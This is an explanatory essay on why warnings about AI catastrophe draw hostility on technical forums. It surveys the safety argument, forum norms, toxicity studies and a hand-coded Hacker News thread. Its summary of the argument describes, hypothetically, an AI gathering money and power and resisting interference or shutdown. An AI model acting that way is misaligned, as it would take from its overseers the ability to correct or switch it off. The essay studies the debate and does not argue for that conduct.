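# Why discussions of AI safety draw hostile reactions in online technical communities

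## What the argument is about and where it takes place

Warnings that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe often meet hostile replies in online technical communities, the forums where programmers, engineers, machine-learning researchers and enthusiasts talk about their work. The warnings come from AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. The dispute here is about the part of AI safety that deals with loss of control over such systems and with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the replies contest these claims, and many others are about the people who make them.

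A 2024 thread on the link-sharing site Hacker News has both kinds. It began when the user evilcat1337 posted *Superintelligence–10 Years Later*, a retrospective on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a reader asked why anyone considered AI safety important. hiAndrewQuinn answered that money and power help with almost any goal, so an AI would have reason to gather them and, unlike a person, might never decide that it had enough. robertlagrant objected that the concrete examples all seemed to assume an AI with godlike powers. Further down, navane called AI safety fear-mongering to "shut up the Luddites", and bluetomcat described Bostrom's book as one of the most delusional they had ever read.

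The comment by robertlagrant is disagreement, because it addresses the claim and would be just as good or bad an objection if someone else had given the warning. The remark about Luddites is motive attribution, which means explaining what people say by what they feel or stand to gain, instead of or in addition to their reasons. "Delusional" is a mild case of toxicity, which is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. From here on, "hostility" covers toxicity and also motive attribution that serves to dismiss a speaker, but not disagreement alone, however blunt.

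Real comments mix these categories. In the same post, bluetomcat complained that Bostrom's models rest on loosely defined terms, which is an argument, and navane added that image generators and chatbots only make artistic content cheaper and bring nobody closer to extinction. Raising a motive can also be fair. Someone who points out that a chief executive owns shares, but still answers the executive's reasons, is not being hostile. Both sides also make barbed remarks. When janalsncm complained that the 300-page book should have been an essay, krisoft, who had recommended it, replied that they were looking forward to janalsncm's essay. The thread was small (47 points), so it illustrates the categories but doesn't show how common each one is.

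### The argument under attack

The safety argument has a fairly stable outline, but critics have trouble finding an official version of it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the AI start-up Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that no single text unites the people who tell them their work will destroy the world.

The argument starts with what AI might become able to do. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Supporters of the argument see no reason in principle why these companies should fail. In evilcat1337's thread, a user called ben_w suggested a modest version of what "superintelligence" might mean, which was software with the combined abilities of a room containing the top expert in each field.

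Developers shape an AI system's goals indirectly, through training that strengthens some kinds of output and weakens others, so the system may end up pursuing something they did not intend. A common comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced a species that uses contraception. People understand what evolution selected them for but don't organise their lives around it. An AI system might likewise be able to identify what its developers wanted and still pursue something else.

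ben_w gave a geometric reason to expect a mismatch. Draw an arrow at random on a circle, and the chance that it points within 1.8 degrees of a chosen direction is 1 in 100. In three dimensions the chance is about 1 in 4,000, and it goes on shrinking with every dimension after that. Human needs have a great many dimensions, of which oxygen, food, light and heat are only four, so a goal that comes out slightly wrong will probably neglect something people cannot live without. The picture is only as good as its assumption that training scatters goals more or less at random around the target. A critic who thinks that training aims well has no reason to accept it.

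The argument is that people might not be able to correct or switch off a machine with the wrong goal. If they always could, such a machine would be only a nuisance. But money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for nearly any purpose, so a capable system has reason to seek all of them and to resist interference. Safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. The usual example is the "paperclip maximizer", a machine with the sole goal of making paperclips that converts everything within reach into paperclips, out of indifference rather than malice. ben_w used chess to answer people who ask exactly how a machine would win a struggle against humans. A weak player cannot predict Garry Kasparov's moves but can be confident of losing to him.

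Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better, would leave less time to notice any of this. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 over this worry. He predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

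Commenters in the 2024 thread doubted each step. hnbad called language models "glorified autocomplete" that could never become AGI. moffkalast thought that alignment (getting a system to pursue the intended goals) had turned out to be easy and that no runaway had occurred. jhanschoo accepted that superhuman intelligences could exist, since humanity is collectively one already, and thought people could manage machines the same way, by not surrendering every decision to them. A commenter can therefore reject the conclusion while accepting most of the steps before it, so whether someone "believes in AI risk" is a poor way to sort the participants.

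### The venues

Hacker News serves programmers and start-up founders. Paul Graham created it in 2007, and the start-up investor Y Combinator owns and funds it, though the site's FAQ describes the team that runs it as editorially independent. The basic ranking formula divides a story's points by a power of its age. User flags, moderators and software that demotes "overheated discussions" also affect the ranking. Users can't downvote stories, but those with enough karma (roughly, the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes) can downvote comments, which makes the text fade.

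Hacker News has strict rules on tone. Under its guidelines, users must not sneer, call names or insinuate that anybody is a shill, and they must assume good faith and answer the strongest plausible reading of what someone wrote. Sam Altman (2015), then president of Y Combinator, used *New Hacker News Guideline* to announce a rule against "gratuitous negativity". He now runs OpenAI, one of the companies that the site's users argue about. A moderator who posts as dang has called sneering a reliable marker of bad comments and worse threads. The word "delusional" seems to break these rules. The remark about silencing Luddites is harder to judge, because the rule about shills seems to protect other users and does not mention companies or research fields.

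Reddit consists of thousands of forums called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators, and discussion of AI is divided among them by subject. r/MachineLearning is for data scientists and machine-learning engineers, and its sidebar directs anyone who wants to discuss AGI to r/singularity, a forum for enthusiasts. The Hive Index, a third-party directory of online communities, lists roughly 3.1 million members for r/MachineLearning (*About r/MachineLearning*) and 4.0 million for r/singularity (*About r/singularity*). These figures give only an order of magnitude, since they are third-party counts and some members may never post. Moderators of r/MachineLearning also remove abrasive posts and vague futurism, if AI Expert Network's *r/MachineLearning* is correct. Because of this division, a quarrel about extinction on r/singularity is weak evidence of what machine-learning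 researchers think. Other subreddits exist to support, oppose or debate AI, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found toxicity in 30.0% of posts there, against 4.4% in general AI forums.

X has no shared front page or topic moderators. Software assembles a separate feed for each user, and a repost can show a message to people who have never heard of its author. Researchers, executives, investors and anonymous accounts reply to one another in public. Elon Musk, who bought the platform in 2022, also founded the AI developer xAI. A post on X can reach a far larger audience than one on a forum. Coxon's resignation post had over 115 million views when Axios interviewed him for *Scoop* (2026).

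LessWrong is the safety side's home forum. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in 2009, and the network around it, known as the rationalist community, developed many of the arguments about AI catastrophe. Posts tend to be long, and readers vote on a comment's quality separately from whether they agree with it, so that a good argument for an unpopular view can still be rated well. For a while the site's highest-scoring post was one in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano explained where he thought Yudkowsky was wrong, though outsiders call the site an echo chamber. Its users also sometimes question a critic's tactics. When *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* appeared there ("doomer" is a usually derogatory name for someone who thinks AI catastrophe likely), one reader called the essay very poor and said that its rhetorical moves seemed designed for staying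 on a "high horse".

### How the camps formed

The modern worry about superhuman AI developed among people who were looking forward to it. In the late 1990s and the 2000s, futurists discussed the dangers on mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4, and later on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky published many of the essays he moved to LessWrong in 2009. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, became a large source of funding and staff for AI safety work. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to academics and executives in 2014.

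In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who had been able to ignore a philosophical thesis now faced a demand to pause work. At about the same time, effective accelerationism became prominent on X, giving opponents of the pause a movement of their own, which wants faster AI development and opposes restrictions on it.

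By 2026 the accusations had become predictable. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed mandatory testing of advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), told readers to expect accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Commenters on Hacker News made both accusations. Coxon's resignation three months later brought the dispute to the general press.

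### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Some of the angriest replies to the 2023 letter came from researchers who think AI is already doing serious harm. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotypes of the two sides in this second conflict. Stereotypically, "AI ethics" people care about bias, inequality, mistreated workers and environmental damage, trace these to social causes, and regard talk of powerful AI as hype, while "AI safety" people believe the hype, care about extinction, and treat it as a technical problem.

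Critics on the ethics side call the safety camp elitist and homogeneous, accuse it of taking money and attention from people whom AI harms today, and trace its ideas to a corrupt ideology. The safety side replies that these critics use pejoratives ("fearmongering", a pseudo-religion) instead of arguments, and that solving today's problems alone would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Bristow and colleagues withhold some of their references to protect individuals, so readers cannot trace every charge to the person who made it. But the dispute is easy to find in public, including on technical forums. A 2026 essay in Prospect responds to the alarm over Coxon's post with the case for present harms, and cites the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's fear that rules built around a future fantasy will leave the industry's actual power alone. The Hacker News user who wrote of glorified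 autocomplete named copyright-laundering and the evasion of liability as the real risks.

Bristow and colleagues call the division false because it doesn't sort people accurately. Many people combine their answers to three separate questions in ways that fit neither stereotype: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly published models are dangerous, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. Open-source developers, security professionals, start-up investors and accelerationists belong to neither camp. On both the political left and right, some people believe in the risk of uncontrollable AI and others scoff at it. The labels "safety" and "ethics" are also misleading, since a biased policing system is a safety matter for the person it misidentifies, and a duty to future generations is an ethical position. Both camps distrust technology companies and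 support many of the same regulations.

The paper relies on examples and citations, not a survey, so it doesn't establish how many people hold the mixed views, and its authors do not claim that everyone secretly agrees. They think the two groups' underlying disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. The safety side expects this to become possible eventually, while the ethics side considers the probability negligible for the foreseeable future. The authors list several disputes that follow from this disagreement, including whether people who voice the fear are acting in good faith. That dispute bears directly on the hostility, because someone who considers the danger next to impossible will be puzzled when a well-informed person professes to fear it, and will quickly attribute the claim to money or delusion.

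### The competing explanations

Other accounts of the hostility do not start from that puzzle, and several could be true at once.

- The claims are weak, and people who work with these systems every day have run out of patience with forecasts of AGI and runaway self-improvement.
- The warnings are self-serving, because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, and because strict rules can protect established companies from competitors, an outcome known as regulatory capture.
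- Safety measures threaten things that programmers value, above all the freedom to build, publish and modify software, including AI models with open weights (parameters that anyone may download and run).
- Critics are guarding their own interests, since a person whose salary or professional pride depends on AI going a certain way has reason to wave off bad news about it.
- Safety advocates bring the reaction on themselves through overconfidence, condescension, private jargon or drastic demands.
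- Forums turn ordinary disagreement into hostility by the way they rank, reward and spread what people write.
- Companies and investors who would lose from regulation pay for campaigns that teach the public to see safety advocates as cranks or profiteers.

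## How hostile the discussions are, as far as anyone has measured

All of these explanations assume that there is a lot of hostility, but participants' impressions are a poor guide to how much there is. In a 2025 Hacker News discussion (preserved on frontpage, an alternative reader for the site), midzer complained that criticising AI brings downvotes. ronsor had noticed the opposite, and jraph said their own comments against AI mostly gained votes. righthand also predicted that at least half of the front page would be about AI once the working week began. debesyla looked again a day later and counted 6 AI stories out of 29.

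The site's moderator, dang, explains such mismatches by saying that two or three unpleasant comments, or even one, can determine a reader's view of the whole site, especially when they criticize the reader's own work. But researchers who study a discussion later may see a less hostile version than the participants did, because comments that users flag can disappear from normal view, as rustystump complained in the 2025 thread.

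### Toxic posts on Reddit

The largest measurement is *Anti-AI in the Wild*, for which Yage Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 Reddit posts from 25 subreddits. The posts were written between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 15 June 2026. Fifteen of the subreddits exist to oppose AI, four to support it and two to debate it. The other four (r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/ArtificialInteligence and r/singularity) cover AI in general and serve as the comparison group.

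The researchers started with 74 candidate forums. They took 39 general AI forums from an earlier study's list and found the other 35 through Reddit searches, links and cross-posts. They read each forum's name, description and a sample of 20 posts. They counted a forum as part of the AI conflict if its name or description made that purpose clear. When the purpose was unclear, at least 11 of the 20 posts had to be about supporting, opposing or debating AI. Of the general forums that qualified, they kept the four with the most posts.

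They then took every post in the chosen forums instead of searching for keywords. A list of conflict terms such as "AI slop" and "luddite" would have caught only 29.6% of a sample of posts from the conflict forums, because people there often express the quarrel through memes, images or titles that make sense only in context. After the researchers dropped posts that had no text, had fewer than five words or were no longer on the site, 64,776 posts remained from the conflict forums and 270,871 from the general ones.

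Three of the researchers read 766 of these posts and marked each as toxic or not, using the definition of toxicity given earlier. They also recorded whom or what each toxic post attacked. Under their instructions, blunt criticism, such as a complaint about an AI company, was non-toxic unless it became rude or insulting. Their initial, independent labels agreed fairly well on the sample from the conflict forums (a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They settled disagreements by discussion and used the final labels to choose among ten automated detectors. The best was GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which then labelled the whole collection.

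Its labels produced the rates already mentioned, 30.0% in the conflict forums and 4.4% in the general ones. A few large forums could produce such a gap by themselves, so the researchers also averaged the rates with every forum weighted equally, and got 26.3% and 4.4%. The two sides of the conflict look about equally rude. Forums that support AI had a higher pooled rate (35.6%) than forums that oppose it (29.1%), but nearly all the posts on the supporting side came from one subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt, and the other three had a combined rate of 9.8%.

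Moderation may account for some of the gap between the conflict forums and the general ones. According to the paper's cleaning counts, posts whose author or text had been removed or deleted made up 31% of the posts originally collected from the general forums, but only 8% of those from the conflict forums. Many of these were presumably spam or posts that people took down themselves. But if moderators of the general forums also delete more insults, the 4.4% figure covers only what remained on the page, not everything people wrote. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the two groups for moderation, size or topic.

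### How much the detector's mistakes matter

In the human-labelled sample, the researchers agreed with 73% of GPT-5.4-mini's toxic labels (its precision), and the model found 79% of the posts they had labelled toxic (its recall). Multiplying the measured rate by precision removes the false positives, and dividing by recall adds back the missed posts. This quick correction lowers the measured rates from 30.0% to 27.7% and from 4.4% to 4.1%.

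But the quick correction is wrong, because a detector's precision depends on how common toxicity is. A detector that raises occasional false alarms will be fairly precise in a forum full of insults and much less precise in a civil one, where few posts are toxic. The paper's error counts allow precision to be calculated separately for the two samples. In the conflict forums, 83 of the 108 posts that the detector flagged were toxic, a precision of 77%. In the general forums, 5 of the 12 flagged posts were toxic, or 42%.

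Zhang and colleagues therefore used a standard method from epidemiology, the Rogan-Gladen correction, which was designed for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The posts that a detector flags consist of the toxic posts it catches plus the harmless posts it flags by mistake. If the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are known, the true rate follows:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

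In the conflict forums, the detector caught 83 of 105 toxic posts (79.05%) and wrongly flagged 25 of 277 harmless ones (9.03%). The corrected rate is (29.96 − 9.03) ÷ (79.05 − 9.03), or 29.9%, almost the same as the uncorrected 29.96% because misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. In the general forums, it caught 5 of 7 toxic posts (71.43%) and wrongly flagged 7 of 377 harmless ones (1.86%), so the corrected rate is (4.43 − 1.86) ÷ (71.43 − 1.86), or 3.7%.

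| Method | Conflict forums | General AI forums | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's labels, all posts | 30.0% | 4.4% | 9.23 |
| Corrected for detector error | 29.9% | 3.7% | 11.10 |
| Human labels, sample only | 27.5% | 1.8% | 20.42 |

The odds ratio compares the odds that a post is toxic in the two kinds of forum. Correcting for the detector's errors widens the gap, so those errors cannot have created it. The size of the corrected gap is much less certain, because the estimate of how many toxic posts the detector catches in general forums comes from only seven toxic posts. If it had caught four of them instead of five, the corrected toxicity rate in general forums would have been 4.7%, higher than the uncorrected rate.

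Of the 24 toxic posts that the detector missed, 10 used sarcasm or mild derision toward a person or group. People tend to be rude in this way on forums that forbid name-calling, so the detector might do worse on Hacker News than it did on Reddit. It also wrongly flagged 32 posts as toxic, of which 13 criticised AI products or companies in strong language and 9 others only disagreed with the other side.

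### Whom the posts attack, and what happens when AI is in the news

In forums that support AI, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose it. In forums that oppose AI, 46.5% attacked people who support it. Most of those attacks came from the three largest forums, while toxic posts in several smaller ones more often targeted AI itself. In r/clankers, named after a derogatory word for robots and AI systems, 84.1% of toxic posts were about AI systems or what they produce. In forums set up for debate, about 40% of toxic posts targeted each side.

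In the general forums, by contrast, 67.5% of toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies, so at most 1.4% of all posts there were toxic toward any other target, such as people attacked for their opinions about AI. In the forums that support AI, toxic posts attacking AI's opponents made up about 24% of all posts. The ratio between the two kinds of forum is therefore considerably larger for attacks on people than for all toxic posts (30.0% to 4.4%).

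The detector was less reliable at identifying targets than at identifying toxicity. Of the 88 posts that both it and the researchers labeled toxic, its target label differed from theirs in 30. Most of those errors involved vague or institutional targets, and it confused the two sides in only five cases, so the finding that each side mainly attacks the other probably still holds.

News about AI brought far more posts into the conflict forums but hardly changed how toxic they were. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator that people used to imitate the films of Studio Ghibli, which infuriated many artists. Posts in the conflict forums rose by 141% that month. From February to April the toxicity rate stayed between 28.4% and 32.1%. It had risen from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, and from then on the monthly rate stayed between 26.7% and 35.2%.

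Zhang and colleagues conclude that these events draw more posts into the conflict without making the discussion more toxic. They did not test why. An earlier study they cite found that political subreddits maintain their own norms of toxicity. Something similar could be happening here, with newcomers either adopting the local tone or choosing a forum whose tone already suits them. Readers can also have a much worse experience even if the rate of toxicity is steady. When the number of posts more than doubles and the toxic share stays the same, the number of toxic posts more than doubles too, and readers who remember the insults but don't calculate the share will conclude that the forum has become nastier.

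This result is weak evidence about reactions to safety warnings, because the events the researchers marked were product releases and copyright lawsuits by artists. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause came out in the same month as GPT-4, so monthly figures could not separate their effects. The data also end three months before Coxon's resignation.

### What has been counted on Hacker News

People studying Hacker News have mostly measured how often AI comes up and whether posts about it are positive or negative. beekthos (2026), in *Show HN*, found the standalone word "AI" in 0.8% of new titles in January 2022, 10.9% in 2025 and 14.4% in 2026. A wider set of terms, including model and company names, raises the 2026 share to 21.9%. Even if people had become no ruder, there would be many more opportunities to see a bad argument about AI than there were before ChatGPT.

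Zach Perkel, who directs applied AI at the company Fractal, analysed the 24,910 posts that reached the site's top ten between January 2019 and 15 August 2025. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) gives his main results. The top ten included 39 AI posts in the first quarter of 2019, 174 in the first quarter of 2023, and 337 in the first half of the third quarter of 2025. The share of AI posts that were negative rose from 27% in the first quarter of 2025 to 36% in the second and 42% in the unfinished third, the highest since ChatGPT appeared.

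FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?* reports that 52% of the AI material over the full six and a half years was positive, based on Perkel's use of the language model GPT-5-mini to classify it. This is compatible with the more negative finding, which covers only a few weeks. As of summer 2025, the most prominent AI posts on Hacker News had been favourable more often than not, but sentiment was quickly becoming more negative. The data end then, more than a year before the events of September 2026.

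Perkel's readers disputed what his categories meant. His article described Tom Renner's essay on the supposed inevitability of language models, which had topped Hacker News, as "pretty negative". rising-sky read the essay and thought it made a fair request, that people ask whether they want the future on offer. ryandrake complained that even a polite question now counts as negativity on Hacker News. benreesman thought Perkel was only using "negative" as it is used in sentiment analysis, to mean an unfavourable stance. If benreesman is right, the 42% is the share of posts that were unfavourable to AI, and most of those could be entirely civil.

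A more basic problem is that such figures measure attitudes toward AI rather than toward the people who warn about it. A post warning that AI might kill everyone would count as negative, while a post that mocks its author as a doomer and predicts a splendid future could count as positive. The share of negative posts could therefore rise whether sympathy for safety advocates grew, shrank or stayed the same.

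*Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN* (easygenes, 2026) has the same problem. It used an AI model to score top Hacker News posts and comments back to 2010 for disgruntled pessimism about AI, making over 300,000 judgments. The score had roughly doubled every year since ChatGPT's release and was at a record high in the spring of 2026. The project began as an April Fools' project, and easygenes describes it as "part joke". The description doesn't mention any comparison between the model's judgments and a human reader's. The trend agrees with Perkel's, though this may be weak confirmation, and the scores cover comments as well as posts.

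The choice of model can greatly affect the results. In the Reddit study's trials, GPT-5-mini found 98% of the toxic posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were toxic, so it would have counted about twice as many toxic posts as the human readers did. Perkel used the same model for a different task, and it may have done better there, but Gizmodo mentions no check of his labels against human ones.

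It is also unclear how much negativity is normal on the site. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach classified nearly 65% of a sample of posts, not restricted to AI, as negative, and found that these averaged 35.6 points against 28 for all posts. Taken at face value, this would mean that the AI posts in Perkel's worst quarter were less negative than the site in general. More likely, the two classifiers have different thresholds for calling a post negative. Six models that Dubach tried all leaned negative but disagreed about how to classify posts.

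According to the University of Rochester, its researchers compared comments about AI in technology subreddits, such as r/singularity and r/technology, with comments in non-technical ones, such as r/wallstreetbets. Commenters in the non-technical forums tended to see AI as a force for improving society, while those in the technical forums were more often strongly for or against it. Luo, one of the researchers, suspects that this is because they have more personal knowledge of the subject. The comparison of opinions doesn't show whether commenters fought, though strong opinions on both sides give them more to fight about.

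### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how people on technical forums reply when someone warns about loss of control or extinction. The Reddit study comes closest to measuring hostility, but it mostly covers disputes over art, copyright and machine-made content, because Zhang and colleagues found their conflict forums with searches such as "AI art theft", "AI scraping" and "clanker". r/AIDangers, judging by its name the closest of these forums to AI safety, supplied about 2% of their posts. The researchers considered r/MachineLearning, r/programming, r/LocalLLaMA (for people who run models on their own computers) and r/ControlProblem (about controlling advanced AI), but excluded all four because their scope was too narrow for a general AI forum.

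The study also covers only the posts that open a discussion, not the comments. If a safety researcher posted a careful essay and forty people replied that the researcher was a fraud, the study would record one civil post. Its category for attacks on "anti-AI people" includes attacks on anyone who opposes, restricts or criticises AI, so attacks on an illustrator angry about scraping and on a mathematician worried about extinction would be counted together.

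Neither method would single out replies that attribute ulterior motives, the kind safety advocates complain about most. Under the study's rules, a comment that a company talks about extinction to sell subscriptions counts as criticism of a company, and is non-toxic as long as the wording is civil. The Hacker News classifiers would probably label it negative, as they would a complaint about the subscription's price.

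A useful study would take comments from threads about safety warnings and have several people independently code each one for disagreement, attribution of motives and toxicity. It would also need a comparison with other topics that technical forums discuss harshly, perhaps cryptocurrency or programming languages. Without one, finding that, say, a fifth of replies were hostile would not show that AI safety draws unusual hostility.

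### One thread, coded by hand

An actual thread makes it easier to see what such coding would involve. In April 2026 the user rolph posted a BBC article to Hacker News, *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, in which critics argue that talk of an apocalypse benefits the companies. A copy on frontpage shows the discussion about an hour later, with roughly 113 comments and no comment scores.

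Some of the discussion was plain disagreement about how the software works. boh argued that AI is just software and does nothing without human intent. ctoth replied that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already starts copies of itself to do parts of a job. simonw answered that these copies are an ordinary feature for saving space in the model's working memory, a useful "parlor trick" that proves nothing profound. ctoth had also asked boh, "You've used it, right?", and islandfox100 objected that this was patronising. People classifying the comments might differ on whether ctoth's was disagreement or mild toxicity.

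Other commenters attributed the warnings to the companies' self-interest. throwaway132448 wrote that "it's just marketing". baggachipz thought that companies would keep raising false alarms as long as the press gave them free advertising. InputName suggested that firms without a technological advantage seek regulatory capture. All three comments attribute motives and dismiss the warnings without discussing whether the danger is real, so they count as hostility in the sense used here. But their wording is mild enough that a toxicity detector would probably miss at least two of them.

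Imnimo also wrote about motives, arguing that Altman had to treat catastrophic risk as serious in order to hire AI researchers, many of whom would refuse to work for a company that ignored it. As evidence, Imnimo cited OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its computing power to safety research, which they doubted Altman had ever meant to keep. They thought Amodei was more of a true believer. Although this is motive attribution, Imnimo gave evidence, distinguished between the two men, and left open whether the researchers are right to worry. The argument is critical of Altman, but it is hard to call it hostile to AI safety.

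An exchange about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had described as too dangerous for general release, included all the categories. b00ty4breakfast imitated the company's announcement in capital letters, called it a publicity stunt, and argued that a company that really had something so dangerous would keep quiet and work on making it safe. SpicyLemonZest replied that Anthropic had given its reason: the model could find more security holes than the company could repair without outside help. b00ty4breakfast's only response was to call this "the biggest crock I've ever heard in my life", which is toxicity alone. The first comment combines mockery, a motive and a reason, so a coder who had to choose a single label would lose most of it.

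People who defended the warnings did some of the same things. DennisP pointed out that oil companies do not boast about climate change and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google to speak freely about the danger. DennisP then called the marketing theory "a giant pile of cope", held by people who cannot bear to believe that humanity is so foolish. This attributes the opinion to its holders' feelings, just as the remarks about marketing attribute an opinion to money. AndrewKemendo, agreeing with another defender, said that newcomers who think they have discovered an old problem are narcissistic, and put nearly everyone now talking about AI in that group.

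This thread probably contains more motive attribution than most, because its title asks about motives. Commenters mainly attributed motives to companies and their executives. They rarely mentioned safety advocates outside the industry, and they disagreed about whether to group those advocates with the industry. Micanthus cited them as evidence that a person can worry about an AI catastrophe without having anything to sell. mossTechnician listed ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, among the industry insiders, and put the word "safety" in quotation marks.

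## The view that AGI and recursive self-improvement are implausible

Many people who scoff at warnings of an AI catastrophe think the technical claims behind them are wrong, and people have shared essays making this case on technical forums for years. Some doubt that anyone will build AGI with anything like present methods. Others expect very capable AI but don't expect each system to quickly build a better one until people lose control. If these skeptics are right, the impatience on forums is much easier to explain.

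### Doubts about machine intelligence

One objection, in hnbad's phrase from the 2024 thread, is that language models are "glorified autocomplete". Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge quantity of text, and some programmers infer that it can only recombine what people have already written. This inference is weak, because working out what the earlier lines of a proof or program do helps a model predict the next one, so the training task sets no obvious limit on what the model can learn. Developers then train current models on problems with checkable answers, which rewards correct solutions whether or not they resemble existing text.

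The objection was more convincing when the systems could do less. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Newport wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demos consistently. He compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about tyrannosaur paddocks before anyone had convinced him that cloning dinosaurs was close. Asking for a path from current systems to superintelligence is reasonable, but his remark about coding is out of date. Anthropic's model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the release of its coding tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. *Is This the Singularity?* recounts that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Both companies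 were reporting on their own systems, and neither result amounts to AGI, but "autocomplete" is no longer a good description of what these systems can do.

François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argued that intelligence is situational because a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thought that the environment is currently the bottleneck and that most human intelligence is in civilisation, not in individual brains. Improving one brain or program would therefore do little for the whole system. He expected progress to stay linear (Mind Matters, 2018).

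Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as an almost supernatural power. Yudkowsky thought this described well how a human looks to a chimpanzee. He also mentioned the Go programs of the time, whose ability had risen very fast without anything he would call self-improvement.

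Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem fared worse. Roughly, the theorem is that no search method beats brute force on random problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this trivial and was "profoundly annoyed" to see an argument rest on it. A LessWrong commenter under *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* explained that the theorem doesn't apply because the physical world is not random, and a machine only has to outperform people in this world. The claim about bottlenecks doesn't depend on the theorem and remains one of the better arguments against runaway self-improvement.

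### A warning about clever arguments

Programmers still share Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk Maciej Cegłowski gave to web developers, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". On 1 June 2026 thoughtpeddler (2026) posted it to Hacker News again, and the next day Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it for a wider audience.

Cegłowski breaks Bostrom's argument into six premises, beginning with the observation that thinking minds exist and ending with an AI that wants to redesign itself over and over. He replies with short counter-arguments, many of them serious points made as jokes. He argues that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to know whether it can be maximised, and that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. A surgeon, he says, cannot operate on the part of their own brain that is good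 at surgery, and Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a chip if they were stranded on a desert island. He also notes that the most brilliant person he ever met lay around playing World of Warcraft.

Some of these objections have held up better than others. The idle roommate is a fair objection to the premise that any intelligent machine will want to improve itself, but AI companies are trying to improve their systems whatever the systems want. Cegłowski also argued that AI was succeeding because of enormous quantities of data, and that its algorithms had no part anyone could keep tweaking. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms have since cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700. But the paper also cites one researcher, Beren Millidge, who thinks most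 of this kind of progress comes from better data, which would partly vindicate Cegłowski.

The second half of the talk is about the believers. Cegłowski cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man found every crackpot history convincing until he read the rebuttal, which he found just as convincing. Alexander concluded that he could not trust his own feeling of being persuaded. Cegłowski then imagines visitors in robes who make an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming. A listener who takes the "inside view" has to answer their arguments, while one who takes the "outside view" can identify a cult from the robes and the remote compound. He thinks AI alarmism looks bad from the outside because it has a godlike being, an apocalypse, a promise of immortality and a need for donations. He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it is fun to think about but can't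 be tested by experiment.

Distrusting a long chain of clever reasoning is often wise. But the outside view can also turn doubt about a claim into hostility in the sense used here, because a listener who adopts it can describe the speaker instead of finding the mistake. Listeners could use the same approach just as easily to dismiss a true warning from peculiar people. The result also depends on which facts about the claim's supporters the listener picks. The philosopher Thorstad lists defenders of the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving machines will soon far surpass people. They include the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell, none of whom fits the picture of a man in robes. Cegłowski used both views, but readers who share only his phrases about religion pass on his description of the believers without his objections to their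 arguments.

### Why working programmers find this persuasive

Cegłowski's best line for an audience of programmers may be "We can't even build a secure webcam." Code that experts have audited and people have used for years still contains crippling errors. He cited Ethereum, a project to turn contracts into software, where someone had exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. Programmers have learned from fixing bugs how far a demonstration is from a working product, and they apply that lesson to AI.

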